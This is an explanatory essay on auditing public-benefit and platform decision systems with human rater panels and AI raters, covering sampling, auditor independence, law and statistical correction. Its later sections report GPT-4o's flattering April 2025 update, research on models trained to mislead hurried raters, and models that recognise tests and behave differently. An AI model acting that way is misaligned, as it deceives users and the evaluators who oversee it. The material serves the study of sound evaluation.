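Meta and YouTube publish estimates of how often people see content that breaks their rules. Meta calls its estimate prevalence, and YouTube calls its estimate the violative view rate. Both companies sample views instead of posts and have people label the content. A video with a million views is therefore a thousand times more likely to enter the sample than one with a thousand views. Sampling views is the right way to measure how much harmful material people see, but the sample will almost never include a cruel post that only its victim sees.

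When YouTube first published the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, in April 2021, the rate was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 for the last quarter of 2020. Wrong flags can badly inflate a rate this low, as they can in an audit where failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless views, they would add about 10 views per 10,000 to the count.

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021, and in May 2022 it published EY's conclusion that they were fairly stated. An audit like this gives some assurance that a company calculates its numbers the way it says it does, but it can't show whether the company's rules are good. Prevalence measures violations of standards that Meta itself writes, so it will fall if Meta decides to allow a kind of insult that it used to ban.

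### How judging decisions differs from judging search results

Google's raters can see both the query and the page, but a benefit file contains only what the agency asked for and kept. If the agency never asked when an applicant lost her job, a rater can't learn it from the file. SNAP reviewers deal with this by interviewing the household, which is slow and expensive but finds facts that nobody recorded. An auditor who can't interview everyone could interview a random part of the sample. If verdicts often change after the interview, the files lack too much information for the panel's score to be reliable.

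Confidentiality also limits who can check reviewers' ratings. Anyone can run a search and judge the results against the ratings of Google's raters, but outsiders had no similar way to check the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board published its accuracy figures for over a decade before independent researchers tested them. To do so, Ho's team needed internal data previously unavailable to outside researchers, records obtained under freedom-of-information law, and a co-author who had run the program. A city can make outside checks easier by letting independent researchers rate a random part of the sample under a confidentiality agreement.

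The outcomes of benefit decisions also take much longer to appear than search users' clicks. When Ho's study appeared, a veteran's disputed claim took an average of seven years to resolve, and the rules and the judges may have changed by then. A panel's ratings are most useful before the outcome is known.

The hardest group to reach is the people who never applied. A search engine logs a query from everyone who searches, but an agency has no record of a family that didn't apply because they heard the form was impossible, so a random sample of its decisions will miss them. To learn about these people, an auditor needs to survey the population the program was meant to help. She could ask tenants in eviction court whether they had applied and, if not, why.

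Raters can also put pressure on the officials whose decisions they review. Many American benefit judges, unlike Google's ranking system, have legal protection for their independence. In 1984, a federal court criticised the Social Security Administration for a quality review that showed an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", as Ho, Marcus and Ray recount. The court suggested that the agency might have been using the review to get judges to approve fewer claims. A purpose check is especially open to this abuse because its raters judge whether the outcome was good. Using its results to change a rule is safer than using them to grade the officials who apply that rule.

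### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In both SNAP and veterans' appeals, the organization that wanted a good score produced the score itself. Evidence from other fields suggests that this matters a great deal. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of audits in areas such as pollution and car inspection to draw lessons for auditing AI. In the strongest study, a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the company they were auditing did. Car owners who can pick their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one, so inspectors compete to be lenient.

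Selling other services to the client also seems to make auditors more lenient, as does familiarity. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. A long contract meant to protect an auditor from politics could therefore also make the auditor more lenient. But auditors learn how an organization works over time, and studies of mandatory rotation have found mixed results. A single fixed term that the city can't renew seems a reasonable compromise, because it gives the auditor time to learn and no reason to please anyone in the hope of being rehired.

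Reviewers from outside an agency are more independent but know less about its work, and officials may dismiss their findings. Reviewers from inside may be judging friends or the people who will decide on their promotion. Ho, Marcus and Ray don't claim to have solved this, but they suggest that reviewers should have real experience of the decisions and the respect of the people who make them, and that nobody should review a colleague they are close to. In a panel checking whether a system still serves its purpose, outsiders could give the ratings, with insiders available to explain how a process works.

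An independent auditor can still do little if the organization controls what she sees. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered only the documents for one of its assessments, and outsiders had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the results. Advance notice can also distort an audit. A study of 205 hospitals in England found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. The auditor should therefore draw her sample after the agency has made its decisions, so that staff can't take special care with the files she will read.

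Some laws do not reflect this evidence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit at their own expense. Raji and colleagues had criticised the proposed law for treating auditors as independent even though the platform chooses and pays them. They would prefer a regulator to choose the auditor or a central fund to pay.

### What the law requires

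The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits. The supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The authority must monitor how the system works, following the supplier's instructions. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these duties for benefit systems until December 2027.

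In the Act, a system's "intended purpose" means the use its supplier intends, as described in documents such as the instructions and sales material. A purpose check tests a different purpose. For example, a supplier could describe the purpose of rent-assistance software as "calculating whether applicants are eligible". Software that correctly applied a bad income rule would serve that purpose well.

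Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, comes closer to requiring a check on purpose. Departments have to monitor the outcomes of their systems on a regular schedule, to guard against unintended results and to verify that the systems comply with the legislation behind the program. They also have to publish information on how effectively each system meets the program's objectives. However, the directive doesn't tell departments to draw a random sample or have trained people judge it, so a department might try to meet the publication requirement with figures on how quickly it processes claims.

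In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on AI to federal agencies. If a system significantly affects people's rights or their access to services, the agency must test it before use and write an assessment that includes its intended purpose and expected benefit. The agency must then monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible. The guidance doesn't require reviewers to compare decisions with the aims of the underlying law. It also doesn't bind states or cities, so it wouldn't cover a state system like MiDAS.

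None of these rules requires a rater panel to check whether a system serves its purpose. The much older SNAP regulations are stricter about method, since they require random samples and human review, but the reviewers check only whether the program's rules were followed. Adding a question about purpose would be fairly cheap, because state reviewers already interview tens of thousands of households a year and could ask each one whether it ran out of food last month. The answers would show whether households that received the correct payment had enough to eat.

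## Which ratings AI models can take over

People can read only a small share of a large system's decisions. Having five raters read each of the invented city's 40,000 yearly decisions would cost $2 million at the same pay as before. An AI rater could read them all for far less. It could answer some of the panel's questions, provided that people check its answers independently.

### The case for AI raters

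The usual argument for using AI models as raters is that they cost less than people. Google Cloud, which sells an AI rating service, describes human judges as expensive and slow in *Prompting for judge model customization* and recommends AI models as a more scalable choice. Some researchers also think AI models give better ratings. Gilardi and colleagues claim that ChatGPT "may already be a superior approach" to crowd workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, as quoted in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which is critical of AI raters. Those workers may be easy to outperform if many of them paste their tasks into a chatbot.

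Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a testing tool from the research organisation RAND. They say AI raters can come close to human levels of agreement on open-ended answers, but list known weaknesses, including sensitivity to the wording of instructions and a preference for their own outputs.

AI raters are also fairly consistent, because they don't get tired or grow harsher after a week of sad cases. But in *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants that book taxis, three AI raters each judged every booking three times, and the repeated verdicts differed on 2 to 3 percent of bookings, even with settings that should minimise randomness. Suppliers also replace their models, so the auditor should use one version for the whole audit.

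### The case against them

AI raters may share mistakes with one another and with the system they are checking. If the invented city's software uses a language model to read payslips and misreads handwritten ones, an AI rater that misreads them the same way will confirm the error. Adding more AI raters may not help, just as a hundred people who share errors are worth only a few independent ones. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026, published by Amazon) therefore recommends giving less weight to AI raters whose answers are highly correlated.

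AI raters can also respond to features unrelated to quality. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports that they favour whichever answer comes first in a side-by-side test, prefer longer answers, and become much less reliable in languages with little training data. The preference for length may be fading, as *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) found that it was now small across 21 AI raters and about 541,000 judgements. As with politeness, an auditor can check for it by comparing an AI's ratings of two copies of a file, one with a longer refusal letter.

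Researchers usually defend AI raters by showing that their scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this means little if the people's scores are poor or if the people and the AI models were given different questions. For one widely used collection of news summaries, people compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies asked AI models to rate the same summaries one by one, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency. Human ratings are often badly documented too. According to Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an analysis of 284 papers on long AI-written texts found that more than half didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed.

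The last objection, from Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is that people will probably always have to confirm that AI systems follow human values, because those values change and people are by definition more accurate about them than AI systems are. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replied that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. A capable AI might then predict what they want quite well.

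The commenter has a point about prediction, but a city also needs someone with the authority to decide. Even if an AI rater could predict the council's vote exactly, the council would still have to vote on whether leaving work to care for a parent counts as a sudden loss of income, and voters could hold the council responsible for the result.

### How well AI raters agree with people

Search companies were early users of AI raters. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft described using language models to label search results for its Bing search engine. They reported that the models were as accurate as human labellers and much cheaper, but that simply rephrasing the instructions could change their accuracy.

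*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. It studied 45 of the track's retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer questions in full sentences and cite sources. For each sentence, a judge decided whether the first passage cited supported it fully, partly or not at all. On 22 topics, people made 6,742 of these judgements without seeing any AI labels, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the same sentences and passages.

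People and GPT-4o chose the same label 56 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. Their labels still ranked the 45 systems in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 for citation precision. But people labeled citations as giving no support in 35 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so in only 18 percent. GPT-4o would therefore have been a good choice for ranking the systems, but an auditor using it to measure how often citations fail would have got about half the human figure.

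Human judges also made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had one independent person rejudge a random sample of the disagreements. For disagreements from the 22 topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original human judge 31 percent of the time. Some human judges had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o had sometimes rated a passage as partial support when it was only on the same theme.

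The researchers also tried a second AI model, Llama 3.1, on the same disagreements. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original human judges. An auditor who used Llama to settle these disagreements would mostly have got GPT-4o's ratings again and gained little independent evidence.

### Why average agreement can hide the failures

In the invented city, human raters fail 8.75 percent of decisions. An AI rater that passed every file would agree with them 91.25 percent of the time and find none of the failures. In practice, Norman found that raw agreement between AI raters and people was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

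AI raters seem to be better at recognising good work than bad. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 language models judged whether feedback was valid. The models accepted valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but were worse at catching invalid feedback. A city runs an audit mainly to catch bad decisions, which is the task AI raters seem to do less well.

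Like Google's IS score, overall agreement can hide failures in a small group, such as applicants whose documents are in a language that the model reads poorly. The auditor should therefore report how many failures people found and how many of those the AI rater caught, overall and for each group that matters, such as tenants with a court date.

### AI drafts and people correct

One way to divide the work is for the AI rater to score each file and a person to approve or change the score. Google recommends this to web developers in Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, arguing that checking a judgement takes less time than making one.

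In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues against having people review ratings that an AI model has already made. Her main worry is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. She cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Reviewers who are short of time end up approving ratings without really checking them. If engineers then use the approved labels to improve the AI rater, they feed its own mistakes back to it as human judgements.

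The time savings are doubtful too. In the experiment with 410 annotators described earlier, AI suggestions changed people's labels but didn't make people work faster. Thakur and colleagues saw agreement with GPT-4o rise from 56 to 72 percent when judges could see its label. They used a different set of 14 topics for this part of the study, so easier topics may explain some of the rise, but anchoring on the label would also raise agreement.

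*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well experts catch an AI rater's mistakes. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 instructional videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They first scored everything alone, then saw the AI rater's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, off by at least two points, and could use 26 of these in the analysis. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

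The experts objected to only 44 percent of the planted wrong scores. They objected to 55 percent of those that were four points off and 29 percent of those that were two points off. They also objected to 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. The planted errors did little damage to the experts' own ratings, because the experts rarely changed them. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's score was planted, and 17 percent of those revisions moved towards the error, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings.

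These conditions were unusually favourable, since the experts had already formed their own opinions. In the arrangement Google recommends to developers, a reviewer has no earlier score to fall back on, and a planted error she misses becomes the final rating. The study didn't test that arrangement, so it can't show how much worse the results would be.

The AI rater was still useful as a second reader. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI rater caught the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The experts' average error also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. However, a researcher had used those comments to help decide the correct scores. When the correct scores were instead based on the experts' own blind scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some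 of that smaller improvement may be due to practice, because the study had no group that rated the videos twice without seeing the AI's comments.

A city could copy the useful part by having its raters submit a score before showing them the AI's reasons. This costs more than rating alone, but the reasons may point raters to documents they missed. The auditor should calculate the failure rate from the first scores.

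### AI sorts and people rate the hard cases

Bridgers and colleagues call another approach hybridization. People and AI raters work separately, and the final judgement on each case comes from whichever is likely to be better at it, based, for example, on how confident each is. In a simple version, the AI rater handles the easy files and sends the doubtful ones to people.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses AI raters to search millions of messages a month for bad outputs that its analysts should review. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at first only 0.6 percent of the flags were right, so an analyst had to read more than 160 flagged outputs to find one real problem. The company then had AI raters judge each output several times and flagged it only if it failed every time. It also softened the rating standards and chose a suitable model for each type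 of problem. After these changes, 49 percent of flags were right.

MagicSchool checked that its 21 AI raters still caught every case in a set of terrible outputs it had written for the purpose. This is good evidence that the raters catch terrible outputs, but little evidence that they catch subtle failures. If each run independently caught 90 percent of subtle failures, all three runs in a set of three would catch a given one only 73 percent of the time.

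Sorting helps find cases to fix, but it is a poor way to measure how many there are. If the AI rater catches 90 percent of the roughly 3,500 failures among the invented city's 40,000 decisions, people who read only the flagged files will miss the other 350. If it catches 60 percent, they will miss 1,400. The missed files are likely to have something in common. For example, an AI rater that treats the twelve-month average as a good reason to refuse someone would pass the recently unemployed tenant with high confidence, so no person would read her file. The city should therefore also have people read a random sample of the unflagged files.

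### People rate a random sample without seeing the AI's scores

In the third arrangement, the AI rater scores every decision, while people score a random sample without knowing what the AI said. The auditor then uses the sample to correct the AI's overall rate. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and it works much like the experts' recheck of a human panel:

estimate = AI's rate on all decisions + (people's rate on the sample − AI's rate on the sample)

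Suppose the AI rater flags 11.5 percent of all 40,000 decisions in the invented city. In the sample of 1,200, with approvals and refusals weighted by their real shares, it flags 12 percent and people flag 8.75 percent. The AI rater's rate is therefore 3.25 percentage points too high, so the estimated share of all decisions that people would flag is 11.5 − 3.25, or 8.25 percent.

This is half a point lower than the human raters' own figure because the AI flagged a slightly larger share of files in the sample than in the city as a whole. The sample probably contained a few more bad decisions than usual by chance, and the method adjusts for that.

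The AI rater doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but the auditor has to meet some other conditions:

- She must draw the sample at random, or with known chances of selection and the right weights.
- The same version of the AI rater, with the same instructions, must score the sample and all the other decisions.
- Nobody may have used the sampled files to improve the AI's instructions, because it would then make fewer mistakes on them than elsewhere.
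- The people's ratings must be right on average. The method estimates what the panel would have said about all 40,000 decisions, including any mistakes its members share.

Whether an AI rater saves money depends on how often it and the people disagree about individual files. In both cases in the following table, the AI flags 8 percent of the sampled approvals and 24 percent of the sampled refusals, for a weighted total of 12 percent. The cases differ only in how many of its flags are on files that people also fail. The margins leave out differences between human raters, which the AI's scores don't reduce.

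| Method | Weighted share of files on which AI and people disagree | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | – | 1.5 points |
| With an AI rater that catches 90% of failures | 5% | 1.3 points |
| With an AI rater that catches 60% of failures | 10.25% | 1.8 points |

With the better AI rater, the city would need about 880 human-rated decisions instead of 1,200 to get the same precision as with people alone. Five human ratings of a file cost $50, so rating 320 fewer files could save about $16,000. The city would save money overall if setting up the AI and having it score all 40,000 files cost less than that, or about 40 cents a file.

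Using the worse AI rater makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it would. As a rough guide, an AI rater narrows the margin of error only if it disagrees with people less often than a rater who passed everything would, here on fewer than 8.75 percent of files. This is hard to achieve when failures are rare. A refined version of the method avoids most of the lost precision by giving the AI's scores less weight when they match people's poorly. Even then, if the AI rater is no more accurate than the system it is checking, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

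The savings are modest, but the auditor also learns from the sample how good the AI rater is, which she can't reliably learn from either of the other arrangements. This arrangement is the safest way to use AI ratings in a published failure rate.

### Checking the AI rater

In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing AI raters. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists three parts to this advice.

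Google first recommends having the AI rater score the same output several times, because widely varying scores suggest the rating standard is ambiguous. This is an easy test of reliability, but a model can score consistently and still be wrong. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study from the software company Workday, found that AI raters can keep giving the same verdict while their reasons change. When the raters judged subjective instructions, their reasons were stable in as few as 35 percent of cases for some kinds of check. The auditor should therefore compare reasons as well as scores.

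The second part is to compare the AI rater with human experts, using measures that correct for chance. Google warns that a lenient AI rater can look accurate if most of the test items are good. In Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, Google suggests using 30 to 50 examples rated by people. That may be enough to find bad instructions, but 50 random files from the invented city would contain only about four failures. If the AI rater caught three of the four, its true catch rate could be from about 20 to 99 percent. The full sample of 1,200 contains 150 failures, enough to measure the catch rate to within about 5 points.

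Google's third recommendation is to use several AI raters, for example by giving each a single criterion, so that good writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, or by running at least two different models on the same output and looking at where they disagree. Giving each rater one criterion seems sensible, and disagreement between models is a good reason to look at a file. But agreement between models is much weaker evidence, as the TREC comparison showed. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that correcting for each model's known biases, using just five sets of human-labelled data, cut the largest error to 1.2 percent, half that of the best combination of 14 models.

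### Which questions to give to an AI rater

Ordinary code can do most of the invented city's rule check without a language model. *The Stability Trap* recommends using code for anything it can verify, and code can recalculate a twelve-month average perfectly. An AI rater could help extract the figures from payslips. In the same study, AI raters gave stable reasons more than 90 percent of the time when the task was to pick out specific facts.

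An AI model could also do much of the checking on whether a tenant lost income suddenly, since this mostly requires finding a dismissal letter and a date. Dietz proposes a similar division of work for judging long AI answers, in which experts decide which pieces of information matter for each request and the AI searches the answers for them. She thinks this suits people better than giving a single number, which is hard to produce and interpret. For the city, raters could list the facts that would show a sudden loss of income, and the AI could search every file for them and mark the pages where they appear.

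The other two questions in the purpose check are harder to give to an AI model. How likely a landlord is to evict depends on local practice, which may not be in the file, and former applicants know things that no document records about whether a payment would have helped. An AI rater can still score these questions when the correction method is used, because the human sample keeps the AI's mistakes from biasing the result.

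People should keep judging questions of value. In Han and colleagues' taxi test, AI raters judged whether each assistant had completed the booking, and people compared pairs of successful bookings to say which was more efficient. The comparison needed people because an AI rater could count the messages an assistant sent but couldn't say how much customers minded them. From people's choices, the researchers estimated that an unnecessary message to the customer was about twice as bad as an unnecessary search behind the scenes.

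## How a panel can give a good score to a system that fails its purpose

A well-run panel can still approve a system that fails the people it is for. Engineers may have tuned the system to the ratings, or raters may reward answers that are merely persuasive. Some harms aren't visible in any single decision. Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge the work, and the organisation under audit may control what they see.

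### Tuning a system to its ratings

Choosing the version of a system that scores best also favors versions that scored well by chance. Suppose the invented city tests 20 versions of its income rule, has the panel judge 100 different refusals under each, and adopts the version with the lowest failure rate. If all 20 versions have a true failure rate of 20 percent, the standard error with 100 refusals is 4 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 measured rates will on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate. The chosen version will therefore have a measured failure rate of about 12.5 percent, which is under the council's 15 percent limit even though the rule hasn't improved.

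Having the panel judge fresh refusals under the winning rule would expose this kind of luck, but not a preference that all the raters share. Suppose the city's software writes a justification for each refusal, and 10 percent of its drafts overstate the tenant's savings. Raters can't check the savings and always find these drafts the most convincing. If the software writes one draft per refusal, 10 percent of the justifications are false. If it writes eight and keeps the one that raters would score highest, 57 percent are false (1 − 0.9⁸).

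Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result for language models. If software writes N drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, then:

change in how often a fault appears = N × covariance of the fault with U^(N − 1)

U is the share of all drafts that score no higher than a given draft. In the city's example, the formula gives the same increase of 47 percentage points. A fault spreads if it is unusually common among the highest-scoring drafts, so a few drafts with very high scores can be enough to spread it. Selection doesn't create the fault, and it has little effect on a system that already behaves the same way nearly every time. Shapira and colleagues studied models that agree with users' false beliefs. In their experiments, scores often differed between agreeing with a user and correcting them, and these differences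 shifted the models' behaviour in every setup.

An auditor can use repeated ratings to estimate how much a given amount of selection will really gain. In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took items that several people had rated, such as news summaries and translations. They gave more weight to the items that one rater had scored highly and checked how much the other raters' average rose. For gentle selection, they predict the rise with a short formula:

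gain = A√d + Bd

Here d measures how far selection has changed the mix of items, and A measures how closely the one rater's scores follow the others'. A negative B means the gains are flattening out. If A is 1 and B is −1, the gain is 0.09 at d = 0.01 but only 0.21 at d = 0.09, so a ninefold increase in d little more than doubles the gain.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items and tested the formula on the rest. For the news summaries, the other raters' average rose by 0.215 points at the strongest selection in the main test. The formula was off by 0.017 on average, while a forecast based only on the ratings' reliability was off by 0.088. So consistent ratings are not enough to show that selecting for them will help.

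The formula doesn't show when gains turn into losses. In the example it would peak at d = 0.25, but Choi and colleagues warn against using it that far out, and even keeping the better of two outputs usually goes beyond the range they checked. When they trained a real model, the gain was about half what the same amount of idealised selection would have produced, and the scoring was done by another AI model instead of people. The method also treats the other raters as the standard, so it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. It is cheap, though, as a second rating of 300 files would cost the invented city about $3,000.

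If a panel's score rises while measures the system wasn't trained on stay flat, the system may have been tuned to please the panel. Gasser and colleagues also suggest watching for scores that suddenly approach the maximum and for shrinking differences between the best systems. The main remedy is to keep the audit's ratings out of training and to use new files and raters for each audit. Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so raters should judge outputs from ordinary use.

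### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models to give responses that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, although each had looked beneficial alone.

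Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so whatever the new training signal had encouraged was likely to score well.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages it. The company chose to act on the users' approval rather than the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

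The button data may not be the whole explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. OpenAI's head of model behaviour said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

ChatGPT's users had no common standard and nobody had sampled them, so they were not a rater panel. The expert testers were closer to one, but they worked informally, so they could only report their concern to management as a feeling, without a number. A panel could have asked every tester whether the model agreed with things it should have challenged. It also helps to give raters a space for concerns that no question covers, and to have someone investigate any that recur before the results are final. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such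 concerns even when its user tests look good.

### Wrong answers that persuade raters

Raters who can't check every claim may approve an answer because it sounds right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes this worse. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic scores meant to imitate human judgement. People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from before the training and which came from after. They had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of nearly 4,000 words, or ten minutes to check a program.

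| Task and source of the training scores | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the answers more correct. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that still passed the few tests people had time to write, and its code was harder to read. People spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

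The training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorer received no passage. The model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the scorer could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The original paper doesn't mention this. Its first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either.

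Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general chatbot preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer scored higher while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The short passages therefore can't explain the whole difference. The researchers did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the other two models, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

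The critique does not undermine the finding that hurried people approved far more wrong answers from some models than from others, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training produced those models. An audit can have the same flaw. If a tenant's file lacks the dismissal letter, the invented city's raters, like the scorer without the passage, can judge only how plausible the software's explanation sounds.

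The auditor can test for this by giving 50 randomly chosen files to raters who have twice the time and any missing documents. If these raters find many more failures than the main panel, persuasive explanations may be hiding failures from the panel. Raters should also answer the questions about the tenant before they see the software's justification, and some gold items should have justifications that are fluent but wrong.

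### Ratings that follow expectations

What people hear about a system beforehand can affect their ratings too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people use one of six AI models for three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. An introductory page described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who read the inflated description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who read the deflated one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed as people used the model but did not disappear.

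The description had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the real model. The quality of their work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion rose if the model had met their expectations or if they had become more confident working with it.

These were ordinary users giving general impressions, so trained raters with a written standard would probably be less affected. Another AI model graded the work, and its grades only loosely matched people's, which makes a real link between quality and opinion harder to detect. Even so, the invented city shouldn't tell raters which files come from the new software, or that its supplier promises half as many errors. If raters can still recognise the new system, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring their expectations and allowing for them in the analysis.

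### Harm that no single decision shows

A panel can't see people who never applied, so its score can improve when fewer people apply. Suppose the invented city adds a long form about savings, and 4,000 tenants a year give up on applying. The system would have refused all of them, and 1,500 of those refusals would have failed the purpose check. Refusals fall from 10,000 to 6,000 and failures from 2,000 to 500, so the panel's failure rate drops from 20 to 8.3 percent, even though the same 2,000 tenants still get no help.

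A sudden fall in applications is a warning sign. To find out who is missing, the auditor could interview 400 randomly chosen tenants in eviction court. If 120 of them had suddenly lost income and 60 of those had never applied, the program would be missing about half of this group, give or take 9 percentage points. This sample would miss tenants who left before their landlord went to court. A random survey of all households would reach some of them, but if only 2 percent of households had lost income and fallen behind on rent, finding 120 would take about 6,000 interviews.

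Other harm appears long after the ratings. A payment can look right in the file but only postpone an eviction, because the tenant still has no job when the money runs out. If the city checks eviction records after six months, it may count the payment as a success, so it should check again after two years. Such follow-up is often weak. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that organisations put far more resources into assessing AI before release than into monitoring it in use.

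Eviction records alone don't show what the payments achieved, because evictions also depend on rents and jobs. In a year when the money won't cover everyone who qualifies, the invented city could choose recipients by lottery. Suppose 1,000 tenants win a payment and 1,000 don't, and two years later 80 of the winners and 150 of the others have been evicted. The payments prevented about 7 evictions per 100 winners, give or take 3. Comparing the two groups gives much better evidence than a rating, but it takes two years, and the city may have changed the rule by then.

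Some damage is visible only when raters look at many decisions together. Because the invented city pays only tenants with a landlord's notice, landlords might start sending notices three days after a missed payment to get the city's money sooner. Each payment could pass the purpose check, since the notice makes an eviction look likely, even though much of the money goes to tenants nobody planned to evict. The auditor could compare the number of notices with a neighbouring city's, or give raters all of one landlord's files as a single item. Similarly, a rater may find a single angry post harmless but judge a week of one person's feed very differently.

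### Work beyond the raters' competence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how accurately people without special training could check facts. The raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer of five or six raters raised this only to 80.6 percent, presumably because many made the same mistakes. An AI rater with a search tool was right 87.7 percent of the time.

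The people were still more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting 71.3 percent right compared with the AI's 60.5 percent. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent when the people decided these sentences and the AI decided the rest.

Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when raters also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they were shown its verdict, reasoning and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. The evidence alone also stopped helping as raters became more practised.

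For the invented city, this suggests giving raters the relevant court rules and the pages of the file where dates appear, without an AI's opinion of the case. If experts recheck a random sample and often overturn the panel's answers to a question, the auditor can tell that the question is too hard. Low agreement among raters is another sign, but organisations don't always publish how often their raters agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training from human feedback, most of which did not report this.

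### When the audited organisation controls the audit

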